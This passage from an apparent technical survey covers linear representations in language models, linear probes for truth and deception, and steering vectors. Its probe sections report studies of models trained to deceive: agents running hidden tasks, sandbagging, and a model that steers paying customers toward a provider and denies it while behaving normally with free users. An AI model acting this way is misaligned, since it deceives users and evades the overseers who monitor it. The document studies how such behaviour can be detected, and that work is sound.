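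Garg and colleagues calculate how many concepts fit in a given number of dimensions. They assume the activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A probe for one concept returns that concept's strength plus interference, the sum of the probe's overlaps with every other concept present. If at most k of the m concepts are present at once, each overlap has to be smaller than about 1/k for the total to stay small. Random vectors typically overlap by about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions has to grow with k².

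If a model stores m concepts and at most k are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are provably enough for linear probes to read every concept, and no arrangement of the concepts can work with far fewer. Non-linear methods need only about k log(m/k). Adding a threshold and an increasing activation function to the linear probe, as in a single neuron, doesn't improve its capacity by much.

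The constants in their proof imply that about 23,000 dimensions are enough to store a million on-or-off concepts and read each one correctly whenever at most ten are present. Squaring the number of concepts to a trillion roughly doubles the requirement, to about 45,000. With a million concepts, allowing twenty at once instead of ten quadruples the original requirement, to about 91,000. These figures guarantee correct reading for every allowed combination, so a network that tolerates occasional errors could use fewer dimensions. The results show that linear storage has enough capacity for a very large number of concepts, but not that language models store them this way.

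The directions for different concepts don't have to be perpendicular, although people often assume they do, because a probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts. In the example with "cat" and "happy", the two concept vectors are 45 degrees apart and both probes are still exact.

### Curved surfaces and their tangent planes

Linear probes can often detect a concept that lies on a curve. When the seven days of the week are arranged in a circle, a straight line can separate any day from the other six. Separation is even easier in high dimensions. With nine groups of activations in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any group from the rest if the groups are tight and their averages are not arranged in some special way. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the shape on which the groups lie.

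In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Its activations for nine means, from 300 to 700, lay along a curve. Linear probes still identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe that distinguished 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means, which suggests that no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

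The curve mattered more for changing the mean. Moving activations in a straight line from those for 300 towards those for 700 made the spread of the predictions much too wide by the time the predicted mean reached 500. The straight line had left the curve, as a chord between two points on a circle passes through the inside. Following the curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended ones.

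*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in a weaker form that covers both cases. Under this form, an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular parts. Some parts are concept vectors multiplied by a strength, and others are points on curved shapes such as circles. The activation is additive across concepts but not necessarily linear in each one.

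They separate the linear and circular parts using the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface of possible activations at a given point. It contains the directions in which an activation can move slightly while staying on the surface. Strengthening a linear concept moves the activation along that concept's vector, so the vector lies in the tangent space. On a circle centred at zero, the vector from the centre to a point is perpendicular to the direction of movement, so it has no component in the tangent space. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear parts and remove the circular ones.

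The method worked on a small network trained to do two tasks at once. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the network's ability to reproduce a list of numbers, which it stored linearly, and reduced its addition on a circle to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tangent part alone was at least as good as the full activation for reading out relevant words on all six sets of tests. The results for OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B were more mixed, especially on arithmetic, where the perpendicular part seemed to carry useful information. The separation is only approximate for surfaces other than circles and spheres, and depends on the choice of zero point.

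### A version that evidence could refute

The circles refute the strong version if we count the day of the week as one concept. A defender could instead count the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as two linear concepts. To rule out this reply, Engels and colleagues define irreducible features as those that can't be split into independent one-dimensional features. Yao and colleagues take a broader view, in which a representation that needs a plane can still be linear. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, which more experiments won't settle.

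Lee and colleagues' testable version specifies the model, layer, concept, data and maximum error. An example would be the claim that a linear readout from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B distinguishes positive from negative reviews in a given set of film reviews with at most 5% error. To claim that the model uses this representation, researchers must also specify a change to the activation, predict how the output should respond, and check whether it does.

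Yao and colleagues would also require any claim about angles or lengths to state which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same, because the measured angle may otherwise depend on the choice of coordinates and not on the model. Statistical tests don't remove the need for this detail. According to Lee and colleagues, these tests can show that activations are more orderly than some random alternative, but that doesn't establish that the concept is a direction.

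The claim that one model represents one concept as a direction can be shown false, but it covers very little. Evidence that sentiment is linear in one model doesn't show that honesty is linear in the same model, or that sentiment is linear in another.

### What a probe and a steering vector each require

A linear probe can work even if the concept lies on a curve, as long as a linear readout works at the chosen layer on the kind of text where people will use the probe. If a linear probe fails, the information isn't necessarily missing, since a non-linear probe might find it. It is also useful to test probes on texts that express many concepts at once, because the errors caused by interference in a superposed representation could add up there.

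For adding a vector to steer a model well, later layers have to respond to the change, unrelated concepts have to stay roughly the same, and the same vector has to work from different starting activations. The days of the week fail the last condition, even though a probe can read each day. An accurate probe is therefore not enough to justify using its weights as a steering vector. Researchers have to add the vector and measure both the intended change and the side effects.

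## Linear probes for truth and deception

A linear probe could detect a lie that can't be detected from the text alone. It also takes little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. In some tests, linear probes have separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but in others they have scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in nearly every pair.

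### How to build a probe

Researchers start with labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive responses to the same questions. They run each one through the model and record the activation h at one layer, either at a single token (often the last) or averaged over the response. The probe then computes

score = w · h + b,

where w contains one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant.

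The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. If the honest average is (1, 2) and the deceptive average is (3, 3), the weights are (2, 1). An activation of (3, 2) scores 8, which is above the 6.5 scored by the midpoint between the two averages, so the probe would classify the response as deceptive.

Logistic regression treats σ(score) as the probability of deception and chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. It uses the same loss as fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with labels in place of choices. Logistic regression can find weights that a difference of averages would miss. Suppose the first number in the activation is a deception signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The second number has the same average in both classes, so the difference of averages gives it no weight, but logistic regression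 can subtract it from the first to cancel the noise. Neither method allows for interactions between the numbers.

A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, so a probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for false statements by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases. At 1% false alarms, it caught only 18.9%. If a monitor had the same rates as the probe at the 1% setting and checked 100,000 cases, 100 of them deceptive, it would raise about 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

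### The exclusive-or pattern

No linear probe can classify some patterns perfectly. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or pattern). A linear probe computes the score w₁x + w₂y + b and predicts positive when the score is above zero. Getting both positive cases right requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be positive. Getting both negative cases right requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, so the same sum must be negative. Both can't hold, so the probe gets at least one case wrong. The score x + y − 0.5 gets three of the four right, and adding the interaction term −2xy corrects the fourth.

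A network can apply such a non-linear step and store the result as a direction, so that a linear probe can read the answer at a later layer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, prompted Gemma 2 9B with the number of items in two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q". The correct bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way the rule points. A linear probe for the bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000.

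### Othello: black or white, mine or yours

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, while small neural network probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

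In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer tested | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
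| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. My disc is black on black's turn and white on white's turn. So if the network stores "mine" and "yours" as directions, a linear probe cannot recover colour from them, even if the network also stores whose turn it is as a direction. The 75% accuracy is close to what a probe would score by recognizing empty squares and guessing the rest. About 53% of squares were empty in the data that Li and colleagues used, so that probe would score 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%.

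*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". The network also uses these directions. When Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to flip a disc, the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, judged against the altered board.

Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which concept researchers probe for. The non-linear probe was accurate, but it made a simple representation look complicated. The answer to "Is this statement true?" may, like the answer to "Is this disc black?", depend on two things the network stores separately.

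### Probes that work

The best-known positive results on deception come from linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. According to Jayabahu, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the training data.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a much larger training set, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of such tasks, their strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for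 the strongest language model that read the agent's actions as text. The difference was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. For agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor running on Kimi K3 did.

Google's probes for Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than lies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each request. The developers set the threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Their results also include a case where an additive step failed.

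| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, scores averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention in short windows, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

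The first probe averages the scores of all the tokens, so a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens hardly changes the result. The second uses the same kind of linear score for each token but takes the highest running average, which catches nearly all the long attacks but raises many false alarms. The linear token scores could therefore detect the attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt obscured the signal. The attention probes learn which tokens to weight. Developers could fix these probes either by training them on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much, or by scoring short windows and keeping the highest score.

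### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a truth probe behaves as a conversation goes on. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, each paired once with "yes" and once with "no", and fitted a logistic regression that separated factual answers from false ones.

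The probe failed after a three-turn prompt in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two questions received reversed answers. On new questions, it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might have been detecting the expected answer, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples with correct labels to the training data and looked for a direction that worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

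Gemma was then given conversations written in advance, as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but scores for questions on the topic under discussion reversed, so that the false answers scored as factual. "Do you experience qualia?" is a debatable test of factuality, so the chakra conversation was included partly to provide clearer cases. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness gave similar results.

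The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a related pattern in short factual dialogues with Qwen2.5 7B. The scores from a probe fitted on the first turn and then left unchanged moved with the answer the model kept in later turns.

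When the meaning of a probe's score reverses with the context, the score and the context interact, and a single direction cannot express that interaction. But this doesn't show that a non-linear probe would have done better. If it were trained only on short prompts, it could not learn how a long conversation changes the activations. Adding data doesn't always help either, since adding the opposite-day examples fixed one kind of reversal but not the other. Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed little.

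### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu isolates the ambiguity behind opposite day in a game with a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes. A probe trained only on those trials would get the same labels whether they stood for the true bit or the prescribed answer, so its training doesn't determine which one it reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

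On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that detects the prescribed answer will rank the true bits backwards. Its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

The main experiment used a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals, which it did on every rival trial. At the final layer, a linear probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while a linear probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

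The mixed probe succeeded because the activations also carried the true bit in a linearly readable form. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, just as the colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of "mine" and whose turn it is. If the activations had stored only the answer and the role as directions, no linear probe could have recovered the bit from both kinds of trial.

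Aliasing allows a reversal but doesn't guarantee one. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes still detected the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The repair also has limits. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that hasn't been caught lying. In the main experiment, the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt.

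Retraining a probe for each new condition creates a similar problem, because differences between the probes can look like effects of the condition on the model. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen versions of a prompt telling it to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on the ally trials of each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a fixed probe, trained once on another version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. For one prompt, both probes classified ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Using a fixed probe isn't always safer, since one trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on bits that the model had to infer.

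The ambiguity also weakens an inference in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Long and colleagues told models to judge statements either truthfully or incorrectly, and trained separate linear probes for each instruction to predict the "True" or "False" that the model was supposed to output. The probes worked under both instructions, which the paper takes as evidence that the model still represents the facts when it lies. But under a single instruction, the required output either always matches the truth or always reverses it, so a probe could succeed by reading only the output that the model is about to give.

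### Other properties that pass for truth

The earlier lie detectors learned similar substitutes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) took eight linear probes from previous work and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

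Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when honest answers followed an ordinary prompt and false answers followed a character prompt. But a probe could score this well just by detecting the character prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

In three further tests, the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have: being likely, agreeing with the character's belief, or following instructions. In the instruction test, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared the incorrect "[11]" with the correct "(13)". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, several below 0.11. The exception ranked incorrect answers above correct ones on other tests.

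The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding cases where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.000 on all three further tests. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the researchers chose the training data to separate these properties from truth, but the character test was new to the probe. The most similar earlier probe, trained on much the same data without the added cases, had scored 0.885 on characters and 0.105 on instructions.

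The probes probably still have other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three further tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### Linear or non-linear, and on what data

The table below sets the effect of changing the probe beside the effect of changing its training data. All the figures are AUROCs.

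| Test and model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe, same data | Linear probe, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of lies, Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Agents' hidden tasks, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | |
| False beliefs of characters, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | | 0.976 |
| Secret bit on rival trials, Gemma 2 9B | 0.006 | | 1.000 |
| Concealed insider trading, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.706 | | 0.936 |

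The first row comes from the comparison by Moustafa and colleagues, where reaching 0.93 also required activations from a follow-up question. On the same lies, a probe restricted to two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated, averaged 0.48, and a difference of class means averaged 0.41. On lies in which a model denies knowing something hazardous, every design, linear or nonlinear, that they trained on other data and applied directly to the responses scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

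Non-linearity helped more in Gemma 2 27B. On ordinary activations, the quadratic probe averaged about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for logistic regression. Most of the gain came from the denials of hazardous knowledge, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still close to chance.

The second row is the clearest case for non-linear probes. On most of the larger models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the AUROCs of all four probe designs were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, however, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network that read the same tokens and layers raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94. Two designs that combined information across many tokens and layers reached 0.98. Those designs are also non-linear, so it isn't clear how much of the further gain came from combining that information.

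The last row comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two new tasks. It scored 0.706 on a model reporting on its insider trading and 0.606 on a model deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging). Linear probes trained on the new tasks scored 0.936 and 0.869, so a linear probe could detect deception in both, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for them.

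They then tried to improve the probe without changing its training examples. They searched the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most, for a small subset that transferred well. Probes trained on role-play but limited to about 15 of these directions reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the new tasks, so these figures show what is possible and are not a fair test of transfer.

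In a fairer version, a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each direction and judged whether the contrast was general or specific to the role-play scenarios. Keeping only the 19 directions it rated highest raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662. The improvement on sandbagging is small, and the experiment covers one model and one training set. Still, both gains came from a probe that was linear and had seen no examples of the new tasks.

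In these comparisons, switching to a non-linear probe changed the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, while changing the data raised it by 0.09 to 0.99. Training data is therefore the larger cause of the failures with lies, although there is less evidence on linearity because some cells in the table are empty. The argument about aliasing needs no experiment, because any probe trained only on ally trials, linear or not, would receive the same ambiguous labels.

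### What a high score says about beliefs and honesty

A high AUROC shows that the probe can rank the labelled cases in that test. To draw conclusions about honesty, we also need to know how the researchers decided what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model asserts it consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or training required the model to absorb it. Their probes are meant to detect statements that contradict such a belief, not an intention to deceive, so a response that misleads by saying only true things is outside their scope.

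The best evidence that probes detect more than the text itself comes from cases where the same words are a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They tested whether probes could distinguish denials of goals a model had from denials of goals it didn't have, and AUROCs exceeded 0.90 for five of the eight models. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", worked about as well without a probe. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

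Researchers also have to decide whose belief the probe should report. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues want the probe to report the ordinary assistant's belief, because users see the false statement either way. A probe that reports the character's belief fails their test, although it may describe the role accurately.

One of the eight models was trained to steer paying customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. When the prompt said the customer was paying, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, though the model's weights were the same. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have seen a low score from a working probe and missed the hidden goal.

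## Steering a model by adding one vector

Unlike a linear probe, which only reads an activation, steering changes the activation partway through the computation and relies on the remaining layers to turn that change into different text.

### Making and adding the vector

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates it with a question that offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Researchers run the question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient answer, and record the activation at that letter each time. They subtract the patient activation from the impatient one, do the same for a few hundred similar questions, and average the differences. The result is the steering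 vector v. The simplest linear probe uses the same difference of averages as its weights.

At each step of text generation, the researchers replace the activation h at one layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α should make the model more patient. Using a single vector assumes that the vector has the same effect in every context, and that the effect grows in proportion to α.

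### Where proportionality ends

Let f(h) be the log-odds of the answer that the researcher wants, as a function of the activation at the steered layer. For small doses,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α∇f·v + ½α²vᵀHv.

The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes as each number in h changes, and the matrix H describes how those rates change. The middle term, α∇f·v, is proportional to the dose α, but the last term, ½α²vᵀHv, grows with its square. If ∇f·v is 2 and vᵀHv is −1, a dose of 1 raises the log-odds by 1.5 instead of 2, a dose of 2 raises them by 2 instead of 4, and a dose of 4 leaves them unchanged. The last term has the same sign for α and −α, so steering in opposite directions can change behaviour in the same way.

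The assumption about context also depends on H. At a different activation, h + d, the slope along v is roughly ∇f·v + dᵀHv. The term dᵀHv is an interaction between the context and the steering vector. If H is zero everywhere, f is linear and both assumptions hold exactly.

Even then, probabilities can change out of proportion to α. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each unit of α adds exactly 2. Over three units, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12, then 0.50, then 0.88. A linear extrapolation from the first step would predict only 0.32 after three. So researchers need to check the effect of α in log-odds before they attribute a curved response to the network.

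Layer normalization makes the network's response to an added vector nonlinear. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, and the model does the same before its output layer. Suppose the activation h has length 10, the steering vector v has length 5 and is perpendicular to h, and normalization rescales their sum to length 1. The component along v then has length about 0.45, and doubling v raises it only to about 0.71.

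| Dose α | Component along v | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Doubling the dose from 2 to 4 adds only 0.18 along v, and at a dose of 4 the rest of the activation has lost more than half its strength. This may partly explain why Panickssery and colleagues found that large doses damage the text. The same vector also has less effect on an activation with a larger norm.

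### Thirty-six behaviours in Llama 2

Braun tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as impatience or willingness to manipulate people. Each vector came from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13, and the test used 500 other questions. Braun measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the answer matching the behaviour over the other answer, so the S-shaped curve that relates log-odds to probability can't explain the results.

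On average, the vectors made the matching answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. The average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompts used to build the vector, and was sometimes negative on the six least steerable.

Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose training activations scored higher on either of two measures. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Separability is the distance between the two groups of activations along the vector, relative to their spread. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the average shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the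 most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the lengths don't vary much, these ratios imply an average cosine of about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly, and that such behaviours probably need more flexible methods. But agreement can also be low because the direction is estimated from noisy data, even if a single direction represents the behaviour well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found similar predictors of steerability in six newer models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the spread within the two groups, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. They then made artificial activations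 in which the concept was a single direction by construction and other concepts added noise. The lower the ratio, the less closely the steering vector tended to match the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and the match).

Braun's other experiment also weakens the causal reading. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences point in much more similar directions, but the vectors were no more reliable. With each of the seven kinds of prompt, 29% to 43% of questions moved the wrong way. Directional agreement seems to identify the behaviours that are easy to steer, but increasing it doesn't make a behaviour easier to steer. However, Braun tested every vector on the same question format, which matched the training format of only one kind of prompt.

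When the matching answer is A in half of a dataset's multiple-choice questions and B in the other half, steering works only because the network is non-linear. If every step after the steered layer were linear, adding v would change the log-odds of A over B by the same amount in every question, which would help one half and hurt the other. To do better, the vector has to favour A in some questions and B in others, so its effect must depend on the question. We would expect a vector that simply favours one letter to have a reversal rate near 50%, and earlier tests that Braun summarizes traced some of the reversals to the model's preference for particular answer letters.

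### Styles of writing, and new tasks

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors on free-text generation. They made vectors for 36 stylistic traits and added them to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they tried two layers and strengths from 1 to 5, then refined the best strength in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly with a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. Language models scored the outputs.

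Even with this tuning, some vectors barely expressed their trait or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhymes, screenplays and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective. A rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but steering adds the same vector at every token, so the assumption about context could explain why rhymes worked poorly. It can't explain the whole ranking, because rhetorical questions worked well and writing in the third person didn't. Subbiah and colleagues also point out that the traits that are easy to steer resemble the models' usual style.

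The vectors were built and tuned on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When they were used for summaries and emails, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became much stronger. Some of these changes may come from how strongly the vector was added, since the best strength for a short question may not be the best for an email.

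*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise reports that steering often failed on complex formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. Hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify. The paper found no correlation between steering success and how far apart the two groups of activations were. This doesn't contradict the earlier predictors, because directional agreement ignores that distance and the signal-to-noise ratio divides it by the spread.

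### Predicting which concepts and layers will work

Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check that requires no training. It applies the model's output layer directly to the activations at an earlier layer and counts how often the most probable word is the right answer. Billa tested it on 24 families of concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, in five models. The highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in probability from steering. For continents, accuracy peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

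According to Billa, steering works when the output layer, applied to the vector alone, gives higher scores to the right words. This explanation relies on the approximation C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v), where C normalizes a vector and then applies the output weights. Normalization removes length, so C(2v) = C(v). The approximation can therefore indicate which words a vector makes more likely, but not the effect of doubling the vector.

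Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default, but this didn't work for factual answers in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small neural network recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of five broader concept families, while the output layer recovered none. Billa attributes the gap to non-linear encoding. However, the neural network had training and the output layer didn't, so the two differed in training as well as linearity. A trained linear correction made the answers readable two to five layers earlier but didn't close the gap.

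The check also applies only to concepts that a single word can express. Refusal isn't one of these, and steering refusal from the middle layer worked in Billa's own demonstration on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Curved paths, rotations and cylinders

If steering in a straight line causes the failures, a curved method built from the same data should do better. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B stored the average of a list of numbers along a curve. Steering along that curve changed the model's predictions more cleanly than steering along a straight line did.

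*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison for behaviours. Its method converts an activation into a small set of features that include products of the activation's entries, then takes a fixed step in that feature space. It searches for an activation that approximately matches the result and adds back the part of the original activation that the features missed. The straight step in feature space becomes a curved path in activation space, and the path's direction depends on the starting activation.

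Curveball steering was first tested on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. When the sphere was strongly curved, the method strayed about a third as far from the surface as plain addition did, and it generally ended at least as close to the target group. The advantage was smaller when the curvature was weak. On Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini, the reported improvements over linear steering were consistent for behaviours such as power-seeking and substantial for many emotional tones.

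These results are evidence that adding one fixed vector causes some of the failures, at least in small models. They don't establish that curvature is the reason, because the method also lets the change vary between contexts. Raval and colleagues also report a ratio between distances along a learned surface and straight-line distances in an autoencoder's compressed code as separate evidence of curvature. This evidence is weaker than the steering results because the ratio, as they define it, can also differ from 1 when the autoencoder merely stretches distances.

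The improvement requires more computation and a more complicated method. Plain addition uses one vector and one sum per token. Curveball steering compares each new activation with the stored training activations and performs two approximate reconstructions. The researcher also has to choose the degree of the products and the number of features, in addition to the dose.

Angular steering rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. In the normalization example above, adding v at doses of 1, 2 and 4 and then rescaling turns the activation by 27, 45 and 63 degrees, so a rotation can reach the same points. Specifying the dose in degrees has the advantage of turning long and short activations by the same amount. Rotating in a fixed plane wouldn't by itself correct the cases in which the vector pushes the wrong way.

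In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retain the assumption that concepts are straight directions and attribute the unpredictability of steering to overlap between them. They define the ideal direction for each sample as the one from its current activation to an activation that expresses the concept fluently. A general-purpose steering vector deviates from this direction, and the deviation mixes some of the target concept with some of its competitors. The deviation helps when the target dominates the mixture and otherwise delays or suppresses the concept. They prove that differences between activations determine the size of the deviation but not whether it will help, so the outcome for a single sample stays unpredictable even when the vector is well aligned. They report finding the predicted structure across 100 concepts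 and several models.

This hypothesis explains why steering is unreliable but doesn't provide a better method. Overlap can't be the full explanation either. If the later layers were linear, a fixed vector would change the log-odds of a given answer by the same amount in every sample, however much the concepts overlapped. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running a curved method and plain addition on Braun's 36 datasets and comparing how many questions each moves the wrong way.

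### Steering in system cards

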